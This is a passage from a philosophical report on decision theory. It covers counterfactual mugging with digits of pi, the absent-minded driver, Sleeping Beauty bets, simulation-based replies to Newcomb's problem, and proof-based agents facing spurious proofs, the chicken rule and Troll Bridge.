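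A reader answered that, before opening her eyes, even the selfish agent would want to bind herself to take Left. Dai agreed, but noted that the agent could say she made no such commitment and that, given what she cares about, it is now rational to take Right. He was not sure how to answer her without showing that something is wrong with her values. The reader then suggested that she could adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only people who made no commitment and have seen the bomb, and would then take Right. Dai replied that she would no longer be indexically selfish, but selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might reasonably hesitate to change herself that way.

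The same reasoning applies to the coin in counterfactual mugging. A defender of paying can ask the agent either to care for its own sake about what happens after heads, or to treat her earlier preferences as binding although she no longer has them. If the coin is a quantum device and each result happens in some branch of reality, the heads branch contains a real person for her to care about, and paying resembles ordinary generosity. No such person exists with an ordinary coin. The expected gain of $4,950 is then a good reason to have been disposed to pay, but an agent who cares only about her own branch can accept that calculation and still keep her $100.

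### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega asks for $100 because the 10,000th digit of pi is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would pay in the even case. An agent who hasn't worked out the digit may give each possibility a probability of one half, which again makes the policy of paying worth $4,950. But while a coin that landed tails could have landed heads, an agent can prove that the digit is even if it is. She can then keep counting the $10,000 only by giving weight to a world that contradicts arithmetic.

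An FDT agent already has to make one false supposition about mathematics, that her decision function returns something it doesn't. In this problem she also has to suppose that pi has a different digit. The second supposition can't be excused as an unavoidable part of deliberation, because the digit has nothing to do with what she decides.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives the best argument for paying. An AI has to write a program that will face Omega in its place, and the AI will receive the winnings. The AI can't compute the millionth digit of pi, but the program will be able to. The AI must decide whether the program should pay if Omega asks. Making the program pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi at all should accept. The program will then pay, even though it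 can prove that the digit is even. If a rational agent should do what she would have wanted a successor to do, she should pay as well.

The argument requires a particular degree of ignorance. An AI that had already computed the digit and found it even would write a program that refuses. One that could compute ten thousand digits but not a million would refuse to bet on Nesov's digit and accept a bet on the later one. It is therefore unclear how much mathematics the agent should pretend not to know. If none, she refuses whenever she has computed the digit. If she should reason from what her designer knew, her choice depends on how fast her designer's computer was. If she should set aside all mathematics, she must also give weight to worlds in which 2 + 2 is 5, and it is hard to see how she could trust the arithmetic that gave her $4,950. With a fair coin, everyone at least agrees on what the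 chances were before the toss. The digit never had a 50% chance of being odd, although agents who had not yet computed it were uncertain about it.

Even odds may also be unwise for an agent who really is ignorant of the digit. The terms of a bet don't affect how a fair coin lands, but Omega could look up the digit before deciding whether to ask for money when it is even or when it is odd. An AI that always pays would lose $100 to every Omega that did this. The bet is worth $4,950 only if Omega set the terms without regard to the digit.

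The problem also may not make sense. A commenter on the post about successor programs asks what Omega should predict when the digit is odd. Omega has to work out whether you would have paid if the digit had been even and you had verified this. But if the digit is odd, a correct verification shows that it is odd, so there is no such situation. Omega could instead consider what you would do if your verification had malfunctioned, but then you would have to doubt your own reasoning whenever you check a digit. If you don't verify the digit, the question has an answer, but Omega could be lying to you.

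*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt to supply the missing probabilities. It starts with theories that settle every mathematical statement but may be inconsistent. A theory's "quality" is the probability that it passes a randomly chosen test of local consistency, so a theory has a quality of 1 exactly when it is consistent. A statement's quality is that of the best theory that includes it, so even a false statement about pi can get a definite quality. But the attempt runs into trouble because Omega must also work out what the agent would do if the digit were different, and the false statement's quality doesn't determine that.

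The problem is easier to define if Omega predicts what you would do on being *told* that the digit is even. Omega can find this out by running your decision procedure on that message, whether or not the message is true. If you take Omega's word for the digit, your problem is very similar to the coin version, but the difficulty returns if you have time to check the digit.

Some theorists would therefore have the agent update on what she computes but not on what she observes. She would pay Omega after the coin toss but refuse once she had proved that the digit was even. She would still benefit from being updateless with drivers and ordinary bets, and she would never have reason to avoid thinking for fear of what she might prove. But an AI that hadn't computed the digit would not choose this rule for its successor. Logical theorists who adopt the rule would have to give up some of the consistency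 over time that they accuse causal theorists of lacking.

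## The absent-minded driver and the simulated chooser

An updateless agent pays Omega because she never lets an observation rule anything out. A causal theorist can try to reach the same verdicts while still updating on what she sees and imagining only her present act being different. But she admits that she may not know which act her present one is. A *self-locating belief* is a belief about which person, copy or moment one is, as distinct from a belief about what the world is like. If a predictor simulates the agent, she may be the simulation, and then her choice does affect what goes into the box.

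Two economists devised a problem that tests this idea without any predictor.

### Two exits that look alike

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. He must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he is so absent-minded that when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

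His plan therefore has to treat both exits alike. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, with a fresh draw each time, the plan is worth

EU(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. He comes to the first exit on every trip and to the second on two trips in three. Over 300 trips he would reach an exit 500 times, 300 of them at the first. So Piccione and Rubinstein give him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first exit. Reaching an exit doesn't surprise him, since he knew in the bar that he would, and his preferences haven't changed. Even so, whether he should still follow his plan depends on what he imagines changing when he considers departing from it.

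### Changing one exit or both

Suppose the driver imagines acting differently only at his current exit and assumes that he follows the plan at the other one. If he is at the first exit and continues, he will leave at the second with probability 1/3 and reach the motel with probability 2/3, so his expected payoff from continuing is 2.

| | At the first exit (3/5) | At the second exit (2/5) | Expected value |
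|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Both acts are worth 1.6, so any mixture of them is too. The driver therefore has no reason to abandon the plan, which makes it ratifiable. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) defend this reasoning and deny that the case contains a paradox. They say the driver can determine what he does only at the intersection where he is, not at the other one, "where he isn't".

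Suppose instead he reasons that he would make the same choice at both exits, because he would have the same information and the same mind. He keeps his credence of 3/5 and looks for the best p to use at both:

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

The best value is now p = 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, but a driver who adopts it as his plan averages only 1. If he updates his credence to match this plan, the best value changes again. When he continues a third of the time, 3/4 of the exits he reaches are first exits. That makes p = 1/2 look best, which changes the credence again. Piccione and Rubinstein find that only p = 4/9 still looks best once the credence matches it. It averages about 1.19, still less than the original plan.

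The mistake is double counting. The driver gets his credence of 3/5 by counting exits, so a trip that reaches both exits enters the sum twice. If he also assumes that his decision changes what he does at both exits, he attributes the full result of that trip to his decision both times. If he assumes that it changes what he does at only one exit, he counts only the difference it makes at that exit.

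He can also remove the double count by counting trips. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a second rule for beliefs, under which he divides the probability of each trip equally among the exits on it. With p = 2/3, his credence that he is at the first exit is then 2/3. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein report Grove and Halpern's observation that under this rule a plan is worth the same at an exit as it was in the bar. A driver who varies p at both exits, and recalculates his credence for each p, therefore sticks to 2/3. But if he varies p at only one exit, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he abandons the plan.

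| | Counts exits | Counts trips |
|---|---|---|
| Varies this exit only | keeps the plan | continues for certain |
| Varies both exits | moves to p = 1/3 | keeps the plan |

Causal counterfactuals thus need a different rule for self-locating belief than evidential or logical ones do. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies the same two successful pairings of counterfactual and belief rule in general form.

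Counting exits has an odd side effect, which Grove and Halpern also noticed. In the bar, the driver would consider a payoff of 4/3 fair compensation for giving up the trip. At the first exit he comes to, he would refuse that offer because he now values the trip at 1.6, although he was certain all along that he would reach an exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein never accepted that only one of these ways of reasoning was correct. Aumann, Hart and Perry had said it would take a mysterious psychic process for the driver to control what he does at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what mysterious process could convince him that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. Causal and logical theorists disagree in the same way, and the arithmetic can't be used to settle the disagreement, because both pairings lead to the same plan.

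They also proposed a test in which the driver consults a computer program at each exit, and the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3. He can accept the recommendation, or he can replace the program with one that continues with some other probability at this exit and any later one. Suppose the replacement uses 1/3. If he assumes that he accepted the program at any earlier exit, replacing it has an expected payoff of 1.8 and accepting it 1.6, so even a driver who uses causal counterfactuals will replace it. But the option to replace the program changes the problem, because a decision at the first exit can now control the second, and always accepting the program is no longer the best plan. If he replaces it one time in four, his average payoff rises from 1.333 to 1.375, so he has good reason to replace it sometimes.

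### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The same double count appears in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of each waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer one half, because she knew she would wake either way. "Thirders" answer one third, because only a third of the wakings, on average, follow heads.

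Now offer her a bet at every waking. She wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $x if it landed heads. Someone who always accepts wins $2 after tails and loses $x after heads, so accepting is a good policy only if x is below 2. A thirder who uses causal counterfactuals credits her decision with one bet at a time and gets this right:

(2/3) × $1 > (1/3) × $x, that is, x < 2

A thirder who uses evidential or logical counterfactuals reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at both tails wakings:

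(2/3) × $2 > (1/3) × $x, that is, x < 4

She would therefore bet on tails at odds of four to one. At x = 3, she loses $3 half the time and wins $2 half the time, an average loss of 50 cents.

A halfer who uses causal counterfactuals goes wrong in the other direction. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with the same structure, in which she wins $1.10 after heads and loses $1 at each waking after tails. She thinks heads and tails are equally likely and considers only the current bet, so she accepts every time. She therefore gains $1.10 or loses $2, each with probability one half. A halfer who took both tails wakings into account would refuse.

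*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves a general version of the good result for causal thirders. In games where Beauty's total payoff is a sum of separate contributions from her wakings, a causal thirder maximises her expected total payoff, as calculated before the experiment. A causal halfer may not, because she gives too little weight to outcomes with many wakings.

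An FDT agent who chooses policies avoids the four-to-one bet by never updating on being awake. The drawback is that her decisions leave out self-locating beliefs. Someone who thinks one third is the right credence, whatever she plans to use it for, can't combine that credence with logical counterfactuals in the ordinary expected-utility formula.

### The best plan passes a local test

The driver's plan was ratifiable for a reason that applies far beyond highways. Continuing instead of exiting gains him 4 − 3p at the first exit. At the second exit, which he reaches with probability p, it costs him 3. Weighted by how often he reaches each exit, the two differences add up to

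(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p

This is also the slope of EU(p), the rate at which the plan's value rises as p increases. Dividing by the average number of exits he reaches per trip, 1 + p, turns the weights into the driver's credences. So one more act of continuing would help exactly when continuing slightly more often would improve the whole plan, and at the best plan it would not.

In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every optimal plan passes this test. Jessica Taylor restated the result in 2016 for what she called memoryless environments, where a causal decision theorist who forms her self-locating beliefs as a thirder does could follow any policy that is optimal under updateless decision theory. I'll call a policy that passes the test a causal equilibrium, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it everywhere else never has a causal reason to depart from it at her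 current decision.

The theorem assumes that the agent remembers nothing, so her choice can depend only on what she currently observes. It also assumes that anything that depends on her policy does so by making the same choice she makes, as an exact copy would, and that she can randomise, with an independent draw for each decision. The expected number of decisions must be finite. The utility function must assign a value to how the whole episode ends, and this value must be the same at every position she might occupy.

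Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer made the result more exact in a 2022 paper on choices by agents who are unsure of their position. It reappears in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. With a single observation, a policy π is a causal equilibrium exactly when, for every act a,

∂E[u ∣ π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0

The left side is the rate at which the policy's expected utility, as seen from the start, changes when the agent shifts a little probability towards a. The condition means that no small shift would raise expected utility, at least to a first approximation. Every best policy satisfies this condition, but other policies can too.

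### The chooser inside the prediction

Newcomb's problem fits the theorem if the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent, shows it two boxes, and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes only that one. Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal had suggested by 2006 that an agent facing such a predictor should wonder whether she is the simulation. Cooper and colleagues work out what follows. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the real chooser, taking one box costs her $1,000. With a credence of one half in each, one-boxing is better by

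0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing is better as long as the chooser's credence that she is the simulation is above about one in a thousand.

With a less accurate predictor, the agent's credence that it is the simulation depends on how it answers the Sleeping Beauty problem. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. After tails it simulates the agent, and after heads it fills the box at random, so it is right 75% of the time. The agent faces the boxes once after heads and twice after tails. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is 1/3 and a halfer's is 1/4, so both take one box. For the thirder, the advantage of taking one box is about $332,667. As the theorem's proof would lead one to expect, this is the policy's advantage of $499,000 divided by 1.5, the average number of times the agent chooses.

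On the simulation reply, a causal reasoner chooses the same act as an FDT agent in these problems, but for a different reason. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the causal reasoner thinks she influences either her physical choice or the prediction, depending on whether she is the real chooser or the simulation. An FDT agent thinks her decision influences both.

The reply also works in counterfactual mugging, if Omega learns what you would have done after tails by simulating a conversation in which it tells you the coin landed tails. Omega needs the simulation only after heads, so when you hear "tails", you are equally likely to be a real person after tails or a simulated one after heads. Paying is therefore worth $4,950, the same as the policy was worth before the toss. The causal reasoner can pay without ignoring her evidence, because a simulation would hear the same words and she therefore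 doubts that the coin landed tails. For the same reason, she doesn't violate MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which applies only to an agent who is certain of her situation.

### Bad equilibria

A policy can pass the local test and still be a bad one. Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs two simulations of the agent and fills the opaque box only if both take one box. If the agent expects to one-box everywhere, she has a credence of 2/3 that she is one of the simulations, where two-boxing would lose the million, so she takes one box. If she expects to two-box everywhere, taking one box in a single simulation would not fill the box, because the other simulation would still take both. Taking one box would also cost her $1,000 if she is real, so she takes both. Both policies are causal equilibria, although one-boxing yields a million dollars and two-boxing yields a thousand.

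Cooper and colleagues describe a stranger case in which twins, Dorothea and Theodora, play a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora wakes twice and chooses each time, with no memory of the first waking, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version, Theodora's choices depend on Dorothea's policy as if, at each waking, she simulated Dorothea three times, then copied the majority choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations.

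If Dorothea is certain she will defect, a single cooperating simulation can't change the majority, so she defects. In her other two equilibria, she cooperates about 36% of the time and about 88% of the time.

| Dorothea cooperates | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| never | 2.08 |
| about 36% of the time | 1.68 |
| about 88% of the time | 2.19 |

The last is her best policy, and the second is her worst. The worst policy passes because the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

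Bomb also has two equilibria. Assume that the predictor's simulation sees a bomb in Left, as the real chooser might, and that the agent cares only about what happens to the real chooser. If she expects to take Left, the real chooser almost never sees a bomb. Since she sees one, she is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left causes the predictor to leave that box empty. If she expects to take Right, the real chooser almost always sees a bomb too, so she gives equal credence to being the simulation and being the real chooser. Taking Left would then save the real chooser $100 if she is the simulation and burn her to death if she is not. She takes Right, provided she values not burning at more than $200. A causal reasoner may therefore agree with FDT about Bomb, but her theory does not require this if she begins by expecting to take Right.

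*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that every game of this general kind has at least one causal equilibrium, so the agent always has one to settle on, but choosing the best one is harder. She could compare the equilibria by their value at the start, but that is the updateless calculation that the simulation reply was supposed to replace. This calculation can also be impractical. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that picking the best equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all large cases.

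### Predictors that do not simulate

Many predictors don't run a simulation that could be unsure whether it is the real agent. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker might only read the agent's face, and another predictor might read her genes. Once the hitchhiker is in the city, she has no reason to suspect that she is the driver's simulation, so she keeps her $1,000 if she uses causal counterfactuals.

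Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might still identify with an accurate prediction. On this view, anything that behaves as she does could be her, and a perfect prediction does. They then ask how far the idea extends when other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. An exact simulation model exists only if the dependence is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, as in the case with three simulations and a majority vote. Simulation models can approximate any continuous dependence increasingly well. If the dependence is differentiable, one can choose self-locating beliefs that make every optimal policy a causal equilibrium, without describing any simulations.

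The beliefs that do this are hard to take literally. In a second version of the twins' problem, where the dependence involves a square root, one method gives Dorothea a credence of 5/6 that she is in Theodora's position, and another gives 2/3. Both support cooperation, as would infinitely many other assignments. If she were uncertain where she was, her evidence ought to favour one of these numbers over the others. But the numbers only need to make the causal calculation agree with the slope of her policy's value. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they want beliefs that justify good policies.

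Even that freedom is not always enough when the dependence is discontinuous, as it would be if a predictor filled the box for someone certain to one-box but never for someone with any chance of two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, the only optimal policy is not a causal equilibrium under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. By "reasonable" they mean roughly that the agent takes seriously the chance that she is any exact copy of herself that might exist, and gives no credence to positions that could not arise.

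### Telling the copies apart

The simulation reply also fails if the agent can tell which copy she is. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who wear shoes of different colours. Each twin can tell who she is by looking down, so she has no ordinary self-locating uncertainty, and a causal reasoner defects. But the colour of her shoes doesn't affect how she reasons, and her choice is as good a guide to her twin's as before, so an FDT agent would still cooperate.

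A predictor can produce the same effect by showing its simulation a scene slightly different from the one the real chooser will see. The prediction stays accurate as long as the difference doesn't affect the choice, but a real chooser who knows about the difference knows that she is real. Cooper and colleagues respond by letting an agent assign credence to positions whose natural observations differ from her own. Dorothea would then have to give some credence to being a woman in blue shoes while looking at her own red ones.

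### Whose money it is

The calculation that favoured one box by $499,500 also assumes that a simulation wants the real chooser to become rich. But the simulation won't receive the million, and it may stop existing as soon as it has chosen. Suppose the agent has the indexical selfishness that Dai described and cares only about what *she* gets. If she is the simulation, neither choice earns her anything. If she is real, taking both boxes earns her an extra $1,000. One-boxing is therefore worse by 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, and she takes both boxes even if she is nearly certain that she is the simulation.

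This problem arises for twins but not for the absent-minded driver, because the man at the first exit and the man at the second will spend the night in the same place. In the twin prisoner's dilemma from earlier in the report, a twin who doesn't know which twin she is can still be sure that cooperating will cost her $1,000. If she cares only about herself, she defects, and so does her sister. She would cooperate if she cared about one particular twin's winnings without knowing whether she was that twin, because cooperating would then be worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000, the same $499,500 as in Newcomb's problem. The theorem's utility function requires this second kind of preference, which a selfish person who learned that she had a twin would not ordinarily have.

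## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that reasons about its own code

A causal theorist who thinks she may be a simulation can often take one box without supposing anything impossible, but a logical theorist still has to say what would happen if her decision function returned something it doesn't return. So far she has done this by drawing a graph and changing one variable by hand. Some researchers tried to replace the graph with a calculation in which the agent assumes "my program outputs X" and works out what follows by ordinary logic. This worked in several of the hard cases but failed in a very easy one, where an agent chooses between $5 and $10.

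### Choosing by proof

Vladimir Slepnev published the standard model in 2011, and Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, sets it out. There are two programs, a universe U and an agent A. U pays out a utility that depends on what A outputs, and A has the source code of both programs. For each act a, A searches for a proof of a statement of the form

A(U) = a → U(A) = u

which means "if A outputs a, the utility is u". The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. Once A has proved such a statement for every act, it takes the act with the highest u. To keep the search from running forever, the model gives A a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a statement has a proof.

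Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain why this proof-based version of UDT was attractive. Drawing a logical graph requires finding every copy of the agent's algorithm in the world, including copies written in other programming languages. A proof search doesn't require this step, because if the universe contains a copy of A, some proof will trace the effects of A's output through that copy.

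In one example, a blackmailer has the agent's source code and a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. He releases it only if he predicts that the agent will pay him $100 million to switch it off, and he predicts perfectly. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy that provably leads to each. It finds no proof that paying leads to no loss, because the blackmailer would foresee the payment and attack. It does find a proof that refusing leads to no loss, so it refuses, without needing to be told that the blackmailer's prediction depends on its program.

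The method has limits even as an idealisation. When chance is involved, there may be no proof that an act leads to any particular outcome. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game of Slepnev's in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the total is at most 10, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so its skill at prediction leaves it with only $1. The choice between $5 and $10 is more troubling, since it involves neither chance nor an opponent.

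### A proof that makes itself true

Suppose U pays 5 if A takes the $5 and 10 if A takes the $10. Anyone can prove both facts by reading U's code. But in the logic A uses, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So if A is going to take the $5, "if A takes the $10, it gets 0" and "if A takes the $10, it gets a million" are both true. A valid proof of such an irrelevant conditional is called spurious. According to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Benja Fallenstein was the first to see that spurious proofs threaten UDT.

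A seems safe as long as it doesn't already know what it will do. But let S be the statement "if A takes the $5, it gets 5, and if A takes the $10, it gets 0", and consider this argument:

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. A finds that proof before it finds any proof that the $10 pays something else.
3. A compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
4. A gets 5, so the first half of S is true. A doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
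5. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.

If A knows enough about its own search to justify step 2, PA can prove the conclusion in step 5. This is not yet a proof of S. Löb's theorem supplies the rest:

If PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA proves S.

Löb showed that PA can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising because we might expect a sound system to prove that implication for every statement. S is unusual because A's own code makes S true once A has a proof of it, which lets PA prove the implication for S. So PA proves S, and A finds the proof and takes the $5.

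Every step is valid and every statement A relied on is true. A's mistake was to treat "if A takes the $10, it gets 0" as information about what it would get by taking the $10, when the statement is true only because A doesn't take the $10.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a program that fails this way. Its agent receives a proof from a separate search program and acts on any valid proof that some act is best. The search program looks only for a proof that taking the $5 is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. This search program is designed to mislead the agent, but a similar one could arise by accident. Suppose U runs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The spurious proof can skip that calculation, so it is shorter than an ordinary proof that the $10 is better, which has to follow it. An agent that begins with the acts likely to have short proofs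 may then find the spurious one first.

The same argument can't also show that A takes the $10, or PA would be inconsistent. Step 2 determines which act the argument shows A taking, and that step depends on the order of the search. Benson-Tilsen works out what happens when A tries possible payoffs for each act in a fixed order and keeps the first it can prove. If ties go to the $10, his result implies that A takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is below 5 and also below the first payoff it tries for the $5. So an agent that starts with 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5 takes the $5, while one that starts with 10 for both takes the $10.

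### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair. Before A looks for payoffs, it checks each act for a proof that it won't take that act. If it finds one, it immediately takes the act. This rule is called "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. If PA proves only truths, A will never find such a proof, because it would then do something PA had proved it wouldn't do. So A can't prove that it will leave the $10, a step the spurious proof needs.

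Trying the highest possible payoff first has the same effect. If A could prove that it wouldn't take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 yields the maximum payoff, so it would take the $10. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has this protection because it searches from the best outcome to the worst. Benson-Tilsen proves that, in his model, no other search order guarantees the best act whatever the payoffs are.

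However, the chicken rule protects A only when A evaluates its own choices. Soares and Fallenstein imagine asking the algorithm what would be best for a program that always outputs "Low". The best output would be "High", but PA can prove that the program doesn't output "Medium", so it can also prove that if the program outputs "Medium", the best outcome follows. The algorithm may therefore recommend "Medium". The rule only stops the agent from learning the facts about itself that would show the difference between logical implications and counterfactuals.

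Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying that the agent has to sabotage its self-knowledge. He also doubts whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code.

Agents that use probabilities face a similar problem. Such an agent evaluates an act a by conditioning on "my algorithm outputs a". Like an EDT agent, it can't do this if it is certain it won't take a. One response is to make the agent immediately take any act to which it gives probability zero. Another is forced exploration, which makes the agent act at random a small fraction of the time so that it can't rule out any act.

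A small positive probability isn't always enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will take the best act only if cosmic rays have damaged its hardware. Conditional on taking that act, the agent has been damaged and should pay a lot to be reset. The expected value is now defined, but it still isn't useful for judging the act. Exploration can also be dangerous. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that an agent that explores for long enough will eventually press a button that destroys the world.

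Some versions of exploration also fail in the transparent Newcomb problem, according to *CDT=EDT=UDT*. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that sees a full box can be certain it will take only that box. An exploration rule that forbids any action the agent is certain it will take would then force it to take both boxes.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a case, *Troll Bridge*, where the chicken rule fails because of Löb's theorem. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading 0, and being blown up on the bridge −10. A troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the first version means that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the agent could cross safely and get 10.

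The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses all the same.
2. Given its code, the agent must also have proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. PA has therefore proved two different payoffs for an act the agent really takes, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.

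So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent wades.

The agent doesn't cross because it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it did, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Doubt about whether arithmetic is consistent would be easier to excuse, because a consistent system like PA can't prove its own consistency.

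A commenter argued that the reasoning is sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would thereby have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The reply compares this to choosing a chess move, where a player has to work out where a move leads before she can call it insane. Otherwise she might avoid a move for looking insane when it looks insane only because she avoids it. Someone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion, but the agent is still deciding whether to cross.

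A second version removes the excuse by having the agent weigh probabilities and follow a "chicken rule", which makes it cross automatically if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses under this rule. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 and crosses anyway. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better, so it must have used the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, the agent is again certain that crossing leads to the worst outcome.

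If q is the probability that crossing would trigger the troll, an agent that balanced the risks would value crossing at

10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q

and would cross if q were below one half. The agent in the story refuses however small q is. It would refuse even if the explosion cost only 0.000001, when crossing would be worthwhile unless q was above about 99.99999%.

Forced exploration doesn't help, because the troll can count a random crossing as a dumb reason too. *Troll Bridge* also considers an agent that uses logical induction, a method for improving probabilities for mathematical statements with more computation. This agent may cross safely many times and seem to have learned that the bridge is sound, but once it finds the Löbian proof, it never crosses again. A simple trial-and-error learner that starts out expecting crossing to be good keeps crossing.

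The case resembles the smoking lesion. Crossing is evidence of a defect in the agent, and the defect, not the crossing, causes the bad outcome. An agent that refuses to cross therefore behaves like an EDT agent that refuses to smoke. This matters for logical decision theory because FDT was supposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem but still smoke. An agent that adds "my function returns X" as a premise and draws conclusions from it treats its act as evidence, and so loses the distinction between the two cases.

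Troll Bridge is a problem for the proof-based approach, though it may be too artificial to worry anyone building a machine. The chicken rule protects the agent from spurious proofs in ordinary choices, but an agent that follows the rule can't cross the bridge.

### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor has suggested that it is a mistake to look for logical counterfactuals at all. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A and finds that A outputs X. Yet it remembers feeling free to take Y. If it could have taken Y, there should be a possible world in which A outputs Y, but no such world is coherent.

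Her first alternative, *counterfactual nonrealism*, denies that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before it acted, the robot didn't know what it would do, so it could use ordinary conditionals such as "if I take Y, I will get 10" to choose. Afterwards, it knows that it took X, and the conditionals about Y become vacuously true.

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) reaches a similar view by separating the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. The belief-forming part has to assign probabilities to what the deciding part will do. If it knew the deciding algorithm and its inputs with certainty, Bayesian counterfactual reasoning would make no sense, so on this view an agent can deliberate only because it doesn't fully know itself.

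Nonrealism avoids impossible worlds, but it makes the quality of a choice depend on who is judging it. An act that is still open for the robot may already be settled for an observer with a faster computer, so they may disagree about which conditionals are informative. Spurious proofs are also still a danger. If the robot becomes sure that it will take X, it can prove that Y leads to disaster, and then take X for that reason. Abram Demski would replace these conditionals with conditional probabilities, but an agent that uses the usual definition of those still won't cross the troll's bridge.

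Taylor came to prefer her second alternative, *policy-dependent source code*. The same code can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, B, and would have read B when it inspected itself. The original puzzle arose because the act changed but the observation "my code is A" did not. Once both change, nothing in the story contradicts mathematics. The spurious proof also fails, because it relies on the fact that A doesn't take the $10, and an agent that took the $10 wouldn't be running A. Taylor concludes that such an agent doesn't need the chicken rule, although a troll might still punish some ways of altering the code.

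Demski objects that this only moves the difficulty back a step. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to write it. Taylor accepts this. The differences eventually trace back to different initial conditions, laws, random events or indexical facts, such as which robot one is.

This brings the logical theorist much closer to the standard picture. She now supposes something that could have been true, as in Schwarz's proposal that an FDT agent suppose she is a different kind of agent. She also faces the old question of whether, under determinism, a different choice would have meant different laws or different initial conditions. Schwarz takes up this question in discussing Gallow.

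But Taylor still has to decide what else changes along with the code. A commenter suggested replacing A with A′, which is identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation, and Taylor agreed that this was one way to implement her idea. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, whether I should cooperate still depends on whether my twin's program changes to A′ along with mine, as it would if we supposed that a programmer who wrote both had written A′ instead. So policy-dependent source code removes the contradiction but doesn't settle the dispute between causal and logical theorists.

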